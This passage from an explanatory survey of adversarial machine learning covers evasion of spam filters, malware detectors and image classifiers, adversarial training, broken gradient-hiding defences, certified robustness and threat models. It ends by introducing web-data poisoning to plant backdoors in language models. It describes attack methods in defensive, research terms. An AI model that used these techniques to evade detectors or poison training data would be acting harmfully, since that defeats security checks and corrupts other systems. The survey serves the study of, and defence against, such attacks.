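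Biggio and colleagues trained the monitor on 20,000 packets that a web server received in one day. They tested it on 20,000 packets from the next day and 205 malicious ones. The designer had to choose γ, which controls how closely the model fits individual training packets. Without an attack, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01, but it did worse when attack packets made up only about 1 per cent of the training data. With γ = 0.01, performance barely changed until the attacker supplied more than 30 per cent of the data. Setting γ to 0.5 makes the model form a narrow peak around every training packet, including the attacker's, while 0.01 produces a smoother model in which a few unusual packets have little influence.

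A designer who expects such an attack should therefore give up a little accuracy and choose γ = 0.01, though one who is sure that no attacker could supply 1 per cent of the traffic has no reason to. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the data and that their procedure gives only general guidance on how to simulate attacks. The choice of attack can greatly change the estimated risk. For example, a designer of the biometric lock who simulated only fake faces would have estimated the risk at 10 per cent instead of 70.

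### How many queries a cheap evasion takes

The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek asked how well a spammer could do without knowing any of them, by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones arrive. The attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. There is also an ideal message x^a, the one with the best sales pitch, and every departure from it has a cost:

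a(x) = Σ a_i |x_i − x_i^a|,

where a_i is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The attacker wants the cheapest message that gets through. Lowd and Meek count a type of classifier as vulnerable if the number of queries needed to find such a message grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the classifier's description. An attacker who had to try every combination of words would need exponentially many.

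If the features of a linear classifier can vary continuously, like the amount of a payment, an attacker can find an evasion whose cost is as close to the minimum as desired. The attacker first changes a blocked input into an accepted one, one feature at a time, until the classifier's answer flips, then repeatedly halves the last change to find a point right next to the threshold. From there, the attacker varies each of the other features until the answer flips again. A feature that needs only a small change must have a large weight. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

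This doesn't work for words, which are either in a message or not. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given word can affect the filter's output is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. But a spammer doesn't need to know all the weights. If every change counts equally, the spammer can start from the accepted message and make it more like the ideal one by undoing a change, or replacing two changes with one new one, whenever the result is still accepted. When neither is possible, the message has at most twice as many changes as the fewest needed. If fewer than half as many changes were enough, the most useful of them would do more than the two least useful changes in the current message, so a swap would still be possible.

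Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which sets all the weights jointly. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but after an initial search using the words of the two starting messages, the attacker could use only words from a short list. Lowd and Meek did 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and list.

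| Filter | Words available to the attacker | Median number of words changed | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most frequent | 34 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most frequent | 12 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 9,000 |

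These figures leave out the 16 per cent of naive Bayes runs and 28 per cent of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the classification. In the other runs, the cost was usually within 17 per cent of the minimum and never more than 50 per cent above it. A short word list was almost as good as a long one and took far fewer queries.

The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because more of its weights were large. Suppose two filters each score a message 6 points above the threshold. The spammer needs to add two innocent words if each lowers the score by 3 points, but twelve if even the most innocent words lower it by only half a point. Two filters with the same accuracy can therefore take very different amounts of work to evade.

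Sending thousands of test messages is a nuisance for a spammer but not a serious obstacle, especially if several accounts share the work. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and say an attacker who knew more about spam could use far fewer queries. They leave open whether what the spammer learns would still be useful after the filter is retrained. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) extended the theory to classifiers that divide the inputs into two sets, at least one of which is convex (a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it). They showed that the attacker can find a nearly optimal evasion without reconstructing the whole boundary between the sets.

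### A surrogate for a PDF detector

An attacker can also use a detector's answers to train a surrogate model and then prepare the attack in private. In *Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) measured how much an attacker loses by working on a surrogate instead of the real model. They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, which can look like ordinary documents but carry harmful programs. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's internal structure.

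The detector gives each file a score g(x) and treats it as malicious if the score is zero or more. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for

x* = arg min ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰,

where ĝ is the attacker's best estimate of g, d counts the added keywords, and d_max is the most the attacker may add. The condition x ≥ x⁰ means that the attacker can add keywords but not remove any, because deleting part of a PDF's structure may break the file. To find x*, the attacker uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the score fastest. The attacker tries to get the score as low as possible instead of stopping just below zero, since a slight change to the threshold would catch a file that had only just passed.

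With perfect knowledge, ĝ is the detector's own score. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither its parameters nor its training data. This attacker collects 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector's designers used, labels them by running the detector on them, and trains a surrogate on those labels. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half for training and half for testing. They set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of harmless files.

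A linear SVM almost always failed once the attacker with perfect knowledge could add 5 to 10 keywords. The attacker with a surrogate did only slightly worse. Researchers call this carry-over of an attack from surrogate to target "transfer". The surrogate only has to show which changes make a file look more harmless, not reproduce the detector's scores exactly. Aiming well below the threshold also leaves some room for error.

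The experiment probably overstates somewhat how well the surrogate works, because its 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training data. A real attacker would have to find files that were similar enough. However, the attacker did not need labels from the detector. The files' true labels gave similar results, because the detector had classified almost all of them correctly. Limiting queries would therefore have done little to stop this attacker. *Wild Patterns* adds that an attacker can use a surrogate even against decision trees, whose scores change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient for gradient descent. Biggio and Roli suggest training a smoother model in the tree's place and attacking that.

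Neural networks at first seemed much more secure than SVMs. Their scores hardly changed over large regions, so gradient descent stopped after a few steps without finding a way past the detector. Biggio, Corona and colleagues then added a term that rewards files for resembling known harmless ones:

minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − x_i)/h), summed over n harmless files x_i.

The function k is large when x is close to x_i, h sets how quickly k falls with distance, and λ sets the weight of the term. With this term, the attack could follow a direction even where the score was flat, and it evaded the networks much more often. The networks had seemed secure largely because of a weakness in the first attack. Against linear SVMs, the extra term made the attack less effective because it led the attacker along a longer route.

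Biggio, Corona and colleagues suggest two ways to harden such detectors. Designers could add simulated attacks to the training data or make the model accept only files that closely resemble known harmless ones. An attacker would then have to imitate harmless files much more thoroughly, which may be impossible for a file that must contain a working exploit. The researchers expect that more security would probably mean more false alarms.

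### Files that still have to work

In the PDF experiment, an attacker could easily go from features back to a file, because inserting another keyword raised the keyword count. This step is harder for most software. A detector may turn a phone application into thousands of numbers, and there may be no working application with exactly the numbers an attacker wants. Berger, Dvir and Hajaj (2022), in *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS*, say that researchers often overlook attacks on real applications because they lack knowledge of Android or prefer general mathematical attacks on feature vectors.

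*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally distinguishes the problem space, which contains real objects z such as applications, from the feature space, which contains the vectors x that the classifier takes as input. A function φ turns an object into its features, so φ(z) = x. An attacker can usually change any pixel of an image and get another image, but for software φ generally has no inverse, so the attacker can't simply follow a gradient back to a new program.

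A realistic attack must meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, though the available method might only be able to add code, not remove it. The altered object must keep its meaning, so altered malware must still do its damage. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so the attacker checks this with a set of tests. The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The attack must also survive ordinary processing that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of unused code.

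These conditions force the attacker to make extra changes. Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious application a score 2 points above the threshold, and adding a harmless-looking component would lower the score by 3. If the component needs a library that adds 0.5 and a permission that adds 0.8, the score falls by only 1.7 and the detector still catches the application. Another application with the same score might already contain the library and the permission, so adding the component would lower its score by the full 3 points and let it evade the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues call such extra changes side-effect features. They can also help the attacker, and it is generally impossible to compute their exact effect in advance.

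If δ* is the change the attacker would like to make to the features and η is the side effect, the attacker looks for a sequence of changes T to the real object that solves

min over T of f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ* + η), subject to the four conditions.

Here f is negative when the classifier assigns the object to the class the attacker wants. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack on the feature vector exists within the limits the four conditions place on features. The converse also requires assuming that the attacker can produce every permitted feature change through some valid change to the object. This assumption is roughly true of images but seldom of software.

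A test on feature vectors can make a detector look less secure than it is, because some of the vectors that evade it may not correspond to any working program. It can also make the detector look too secure if the designer sets the wrong limits on the attacker. Many such tests restrict how many features the attacker can change. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that this limit matters less for real software, where an attacker can add a lot of code as long as the result works and looks normal.

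They used the four conditions to find weaknesses in earlier attacks on malware detectors. One attack added permissions that the application never used, and a simple check could remove them. Another left traces that a defender could find without machine learning. A third may have changed what the programs did, which could explain why many of them stopped working.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" presents an attack that copies working pieces of code from harmless Android applications into malicious ones. It removes nothing, so the malicious functions stay intact. The attacker has perfect knowledge of the target, DREBIN, a linear detector that checks whether an application contains certain components, permissions and web addresses. The paper also tests the attack on Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has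 to change more features. In experiments with 170,000 applications from 2017 and 2018, the attack evaded both detectors and took only minutes, on average, to produce each altered application. Both detectors examine an application's code without running it, so the results do not show how well the attack would work against a detector that monitors what the application does.

### The Cylance bypass

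In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, announced a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that relied heavily on a learned model to recognise malware. The researchers had a copy of the software and could take it apart, so they knew much more about it than a customer who sees only its verdicts. They did not need access to the training data or the ability to change the model.

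They found that the product was unusually likely to classify files as harmless if they resembled a particular video game. When they added text from the game to known malware, the product classified most of the altered files as harmless. The malware still worked because the added text played no part in running it. By the criteria of Pierazzi and colleagues, the change was easy to make and preserved the program's behaviour, but it might not have worked against a tool that ignored unused text.

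Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought earlier that year, confirmed the problem but disputed that the bypass was universal. It said the technique could bypass one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company said it had corrected the scoring on its own servers and would send an update to customers' computers within days.

### A detector that answers at random

Another possible defence is to make the detector's answers less predictable. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) propose turning one classifier into several, each trained on a different selection of features. For every new input, the system picks some of these classifiers at random and adds up their predictions, so an attacker who sends a series of queries probes a slightly different detector each time.

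In this narrow threat model, the attacker starts with a malicious input that the detector catches, sees only the label the detector assigns, and cannot influence training. The attacker can make any number of queries but wants to make as few as possible, because each one might attract attention. The attack, Multi-Line Search, comes from the same line of work as Lowd and Meek's query problem. It tests changes in several directions and uses binary search to find the smallest change that evades the detector.

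Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues choose the features by measuring how much accuracy falls when they shuffle a feature's values and how much it changes when they add a little noise. They prefer features that are important for accuracy but not sensitive to noise. They also add noise to the training data. In their experiment, the system has ten classifiers and uses about a third of them for each answer.

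| Version | Accuracy without an attack | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original SVM | 94.2% | 100% |
| Full defence | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |
| Without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| Without added noise in training | 97.2% | 36.8% |

The attacker also used more queries against the full defence than against the SVM in 78 per cent of cases. Removing the random answers raised the attacker's success rate by only about 3 percentage points. Feature selection did much more to lower it.

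In these results, the defended system was both more robust and more accurate than the original. But the data were 600 artificial points with ten features each, and the experiment did not require altered points to correspond to working programs. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data may miss the complexity of real applications and that they did not compare their method with other robust designs. Multi-Line Search works best when the detector gives consistent answers, but an attacker who knew about the random choice could send each query several times and use the most common answer, though this would take more queries.

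Overall accuracy, which did not reflect most of the bank's losses, is also a poor guide to the drawbacks of a malware defence. If a detector checks a million harmless files a day, a rise in its false positive rate from 0.5 to 1 per cent means 5,000 more false alarms. To keep the rate at 0.5 per cent, the designer would have to raise the threshold and let more malware through. The drawback of making the detector robust is the extra malware it misses at that fixed rate when nobody is attacking it. The experiment with artificial points did not measure this.

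## Image classifiers trained against small perturbations

An altered photograph doesn't have to run as a program, as malware does, so an attacker can use an image classifier's gradient to find an input that fools it. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes almost too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify an image. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. For years afterwards, most research on them used one attacker model, in which the attacker knows everything about the classifier and can change an image by no more than a fixed distance.

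### Measuring the change

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) sets out this threat model precisely. The attacker has white-box knowledge of the classifier and wants it to give a wrong label. The attacker does not choose the starting image x, but can add to it any perturbation δ from a permitted set S.

To define S, a designer needs a way to measure distance. A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, usually between 0 and 255. The two most common distances are

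‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i| and ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²).

The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. With a limit of 8, the attacker can change every number by up to 8. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, so the attacker can change a few numbers a lot or many numbers a little. Researchers usually quote it after rescaling the numbers to lie between 0 and 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, an ℓ2 limit of 1 then allows the attacker to change one number by the full 255, or a hundred numbers by about 25 each, or a thousand by about 8 each.

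The designer uses distance as a substitute for human perception, assuming that a small enough change can't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Any change of label within the distance limit therefore counts as a classifier error.

### One round of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on input x with true label y. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation:

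min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. If the loss were small for every δ in S, no attack within the model could succeed, however the attacker searched. Finding the true maximum is generally impractical for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step is

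x_next = Π(x_now + α sgn(∇ₓL)),

where ∇ₓL shows how the loss changes with each number in the image, sgn keeps only the direction of the change, α is the step size, and Π brings the result back within the permitted distance of the original.

They trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8. In each round, the algorithm shifts every number in a batch of images by a random amount within the limit. It then takes seven steps of size 2 in the direction that raises the loss. A number that starts at 100, for example, has to stay between 92 and 108. Suppose the random shift moves it to 103. If the loss keeps rising with that number, the first three steps take it to 105, 107 and 108, because the projection cuts 109 back to 108. If the direction then reverses, the fourth step takes it to 106.

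After the seventh step, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, keeping their original labels. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the update as

θ ← θ − η (1/N) Σ ∇_θ L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i*), y_i),

where f_θ is the network, N is the number of images in the batch, δ_i* is the perturbation found for image i, and η is the learning rate. The next round attacks the updated network. A round needs eight gradient computations for each image, seven for the attack and one for the update, while ordinary training needs one.

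The larger of the two networks that Mądry and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training. They report these results after adversarial training:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, prepared on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

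The defence therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the strongest attack still makes the network misclassify more than half the images. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory". They did better on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where accuracy under the strongest attack was 89.3 per cent.

The attack used in training has to be strong. Networks trained against a single large gradient step learned to resist only that step, and PGD still defeated them. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though they could learn the task well without an attacker.

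To examine whether a different attack could do much better than PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it always ended at a similar loss. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients. Their experiment tested only one kind of search, so an isolated perturbation that does far more damage could still exist.

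### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can also stop PGD by making the gradient useless. The network is no less vulnerable, because perturbations within the permitted distance still fool it, but PGD no longer finds them. The neural networks in the PDF experiment benefited from the same effect until the researchers changed their attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box security without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The attacks could not break adversarial training, which had 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, or a variant of it that claimed much less.

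Athalye and colleagues found three ways a defence can hide gradients. One is to add a step that has no useful gradient, such as thermometer encoding, which replaces each number in an image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.68 leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero, although changing 0.69 to 0.71 would flip a digit. To attack this defence, they ran each image through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still produces an adversarial example.

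Another way is to add randomness. One defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it with a random border, so a perturbation designed for one draw might fail on the next. Its designers considered an attack on all the possible draws "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of draws, using the fact that

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where t is the random transformation.

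The third way is to pass the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. PixelDefend, for example, uses a second network to move each image towards a more typical one before classifying it. The attackers again replaced this step with a simple approximation when they calculated the gradient.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' strongest attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
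|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

The tests of random resizing used a different set of images from the tests of the other two defences, so their results are not comparable. Combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy to 80 per cent, but the new attack reduced it to 30 per cent, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

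Their own results suggested that the white-box attack was too weak. It left accuracy at 80 per cent, although an attack prepared on a different network, with less information, had cut it to 67. Athalye and colleagues list several other signs of a faulty attack. A single gradient step may work better than many, random guessing may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or a larger permitted distance may not help the attacker. An attack with no limit on distance should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack itself is faulty.

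### Adaptive attacks as the standard test

Athalye and colleagues argue that designers should completely specify a defence before it faces an adaptive attack, and that only the attacker model should limit the attack. If the designers change the defence in response, they need a new adaptive attack. Few designers ran such tests in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their own designers. They broke all thirteen, pushing accuracy substantially below the published figures, and found that most added no robustness at all. The thirteen are not a random sample, because each was picked to illustrate a distinct idea, but the researchers did not drop any that proved hard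 to break.

Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the ones the defences' designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, or had added terms to the attacker's objective that made it harder to optimise. Some objectives were wrong because even a perfect solution would not have fooled the classifier. Against defences that detect adversarial examples, Tramèr and colleagues often altered the attacked image until the network's internal representation of it matched that of a natural image from another class. This made the altered image hard to detect by examining its internal representation.

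In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues designed attacks by hand against thirteen defences. No single strategy would have worked against all of them, so they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. That conclusion may not hold for later tools.

A defence is hard to test because it has to withstand every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counts 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among the works cited in 16 surveys, though these counts depend on what the survey authors chose to cite. Zhang suggests that the difference in standards partly explains why there are more attack papers, and adds that researchers often test attacks under conditions that favour the attacker.

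*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), written by several of the researchers behind these studies, sets out rules for testing defences. It asks designers first to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, so that others can disprove a false claim about the defence. Designers must assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, except for secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries, such as a cryptographic key. Fresh random numbers for every input meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

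Designers should then try hard to break their own defence. They should attack the whole system, including any preprocessing of the input, with several kinds of attack, including some that need no gradient and some prepared on a surrogate model. They should check that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't help the attacker, and plot the attack success rate against the permitted distance, increasing the distance until the rate reaches 100 per cent. They should also report accuracy without an attack. They should publish their code and trained models, since Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as testing them.

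Another rule is to count an image as correctly classified only if none of the attacks fools the classifier on it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 images out of 100 and a second attack fools it on 40 others. Its accuracy is 60 per cent against each attack alone, but the correct figure to report is 20 per cent, because an attacker can try both on every image.

The rules also apply to attackers. If a defence is claimed to be secure only within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, an adversarial example at a greater distance may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues also warn against treating the rules as a checklist, because a worthless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences known at the time, including adversarial training, failed at least one.

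### A guarantee from random noise

A classifier that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against the next one, so some researchers look for a proof that no perturbation within a certain distance can change its answer. Exact proofs were infeasible for large networks, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a new classifier around the network and proved a guarantee of this kind for the new classifier instead.

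Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the image many times, asks f to classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε is Gaussian, which means that it follows the bell curve, and it affects every number in the image independently. The parameter σ sets its strength. Let pA be the probability of the most common class and pB the probability of the second most common. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

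R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker limited to a total change of that size could change one number in the image by 163 or a thousand numbers by about 5 each.

The proof rests on the fact that a small shift of the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so most of the copies from before and after the shift overlap. With two classes, the worst possible f is one whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the shift. Even then, the share of copies in class A falls only to

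Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, a shift of 0.3 reduces the share from 90 per cent to 75 per cent at worst. A shift of 0.64 can reduce it to 50 per cent, at which point the majority can change. The argument does not depend on how f works inside, so f can be a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them. It classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then another 100,000 to find a value that pA almost certainly exceeds, and uses one minus that value for pB. If the value for pA is not above one half, the method gives no answer. Cohen and colleagues allowed at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying each picture from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes,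 took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate, which needs only about 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the method labels correctly with a radius of at least the stated size. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results for ImageNet and lists each radius beside the σ that worked best for it.

| σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
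|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, and 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture. The radii are also small for images of this size. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and spreading an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 evenly over them changes each by only a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ∞ limit of 8 steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would allow an ℓ2 distance of about 12 on a picture of this size.

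Within the radius, the certificate holds against every attacker, including one who knows the network, the noise level and the proof. Each certificate covers only one image and doesn't guarantee that its label is correct. If an attacker has already moved an image by less than the radius, the original lies within the certified region and has the same label. But an attacker who moves the image further may get a certificate for the wrong label. The guarantee doesn't cover a rotated or cropped image either, unless the pixel values change very little. An attacker may also be able to alter an image so that the two leading classes are nearly tied and the system often refuses to answer.

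*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes and negative results about what smoothing can achieve. Certified defences in general remain hard to scale. Zhang, drawing on an earlier survey, notes that methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often do not transfer well to larger or more realistic settings.

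### Who moves first

In adversarial training, the defender first fixes the network, and the attacker then designs a perturbation for it. Moving second gives the attacker a large advantage. If the attacker had to commit to a method before seeing the defender's model, the defender could collect examples of the method's output and train a classifier on them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that several early detectors of adversarial examples worked only when the attacker committed first, and failed once attackers took the detector into account.

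Suppose a defender has two classifiers and an attacker has two perturbations, one that fools only the first classifier and one that fools only the second. The attacker can always succeed if they know which classifier the defender will use, and the defender can always prevent this if they know which perturbation is coming. If the defender chooses the classifier by coin toss for each image, after the attacker has chosen a perturbation, either perturbation succeeds half the time, even if the attacker knows about the coin toss.

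In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study the general case, writing the defender's problem as a minimum over classifiers of a maximum over attacks. They note that reversing the order can change the result. They show that if neither side randomises and each change to an input carries even a small penalty for the attacker, the game has no equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. For example, if a classifier separates cats from dogs, the attacker moves every cat near the boundary just across it, and every dog near the boundary the other way. The strip on the cat side now contains only dogs, so a defender who knew the attack would relabel it. That creates a new boundary and the attacker starts again, so the two sides never settle, as with the spammers and filters of Dalvi and colleagues.

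No single fixed classifier is therefore best against every attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that, for any given fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst case. Meunier and colleagues (2021) let both sides randomise in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Under mild conditions, the lowest error rate that the defender can guarantee then equals the highest that an attacker can force without knowing the classifier, so the defender no longer loses anything by moving first. In the coin example, both rates are 50 per cent.

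These theorems do not provide a way to find a good mixture or predict its error rate. Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture on CIFAR-10 and reported 55 per cent accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42 per cent for adversarial training. This result relies on attacks run by the defence's own designers, as did the claims that Tramèr and colleagues overturned.

Randomness helps only if the classifiers have different weaknesses, since a perturbation that fools all of them works whichever one is drawn. This may be why random selection contributed so little to the malware defence that Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues tested. The benefit also depends on how many times the attacker can try. If each attempt has an even chance of success, as with the coin, five attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. That may be enough for someone uploading a banned picture, but not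 for someone who loses a stolen card after one refusal. Randomised smoothing does not rely on unpredictability in this way, because it uses noise to compute a majority answer that hardly varies between runs.

### Whether attackers make small changes

Gilmer and colleagues object to the attacker model itself. They argue that most defence papers study a game that corresponds to no real security problem, because few attackers have to start from an image someone else has chosen and keep their changes too small to see. They distinguish five sets of rules:

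| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | The standard model in research |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | Hidden commands to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Any input with the required content | Malware that still works |
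| Anything at all | An attacker with no observer to deceive |

Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers want to see the match, so they don't mind a cropped picture or a wide border, and pirates have even filmed a television screen. A network that resists changes of up to 8 in each pixel value offers no assurance against such alterations. The same objection applies to the manipulated phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe, which are cropped and blurred.

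Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-perturbation model is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well, but they defend it as a first test. The limit on perturbation size is exact, so research groups can measure the same thing and refute each other's results. Carlini and colleagues think a classifier that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. The test is also useful outside security. A system that fails on one input in a billion will probably pass a million random tests, but a deliberate search for the worst case might find the failure.

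The two positions are largely compatible. The argument for the small-perturbation model is about what it means when a classifier fails the test. It is convincing when the real attacker could also make small changes, as the pirate could, but weaker for malware, where many small changes to the features correspond to no working program. Gilmer and colleagues are concerned with what it means when a classifier passes, and Carlini and colleagues agree that passing proves little about other attackers. A company that adopted adversarial training to stop pirates would lose some accuracy on ordinary videos to protect against an attack that pirates don't need to use.

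Researchers have been vague about what attackers know as well as what they can do. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, represent each piece of information as an oracle, an imaginary source that the attacker can consult. They sort the oracles into four groups, covering the model, the data, the training process and the defence. One oracle dominates another if the attacker could efficiently work out the second's answers from the first's. For example, the model's scores for every class dominate its predicted label, because an attacker can read the label off the scores but can't recover the scores from the label. Some oracles can't be ranked this way. Training data and query access each give an attacker information that the other doesn't, so calling both attackers "black-box" hides a difference in what they know.

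The scheme also accommodates all five of Gilmer and colleagues' sets of rules. It replaces a fixed distance with a "distinguisher", which represents whatever person or system might notice the attack. An attack is undetectable if the distinguisher flags altered and ordinary inputs equally often. Distances such as ℓ∞ then roughly approximate a human distinguisher.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum used the scheme to compare published attacks on image classifiers. Information about the model had by far the largest effect on how well an attack worked. But attackers who could not query the model did almost as well if they knew enough about its training data or training process. A company that keeps its model's parameters secret but trains a standard network on public images may therefore be less protected than it expects.

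## Language models trained on data an attacker can edit

An attacker who knows what data an image classifier was trained on can fool it more easily. If the data came from the public web, the attacker may also be able to write some of it. Developers of large language models rely heavily on web data. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. In pretraining, it learns from billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages that no one at the company has read. In post-training, the developer trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

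The attacker is an outsider who can publish or alter a small amount of web text before a developer collects it. This attacker knows roughly how training works and which public collections developers use, but cannot touch the training code, the parameters or the post-training data. The usual goal is a backdoor. Poisoning can also threaten privacy, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites evidence that it can help reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. Unlike the Berkeley spammer, whose every message entered the filter's training data, this attacker has to get text through web crawlers and quality filters, and that text will make up a tiny share of the training data.

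### What it costs to edit the web

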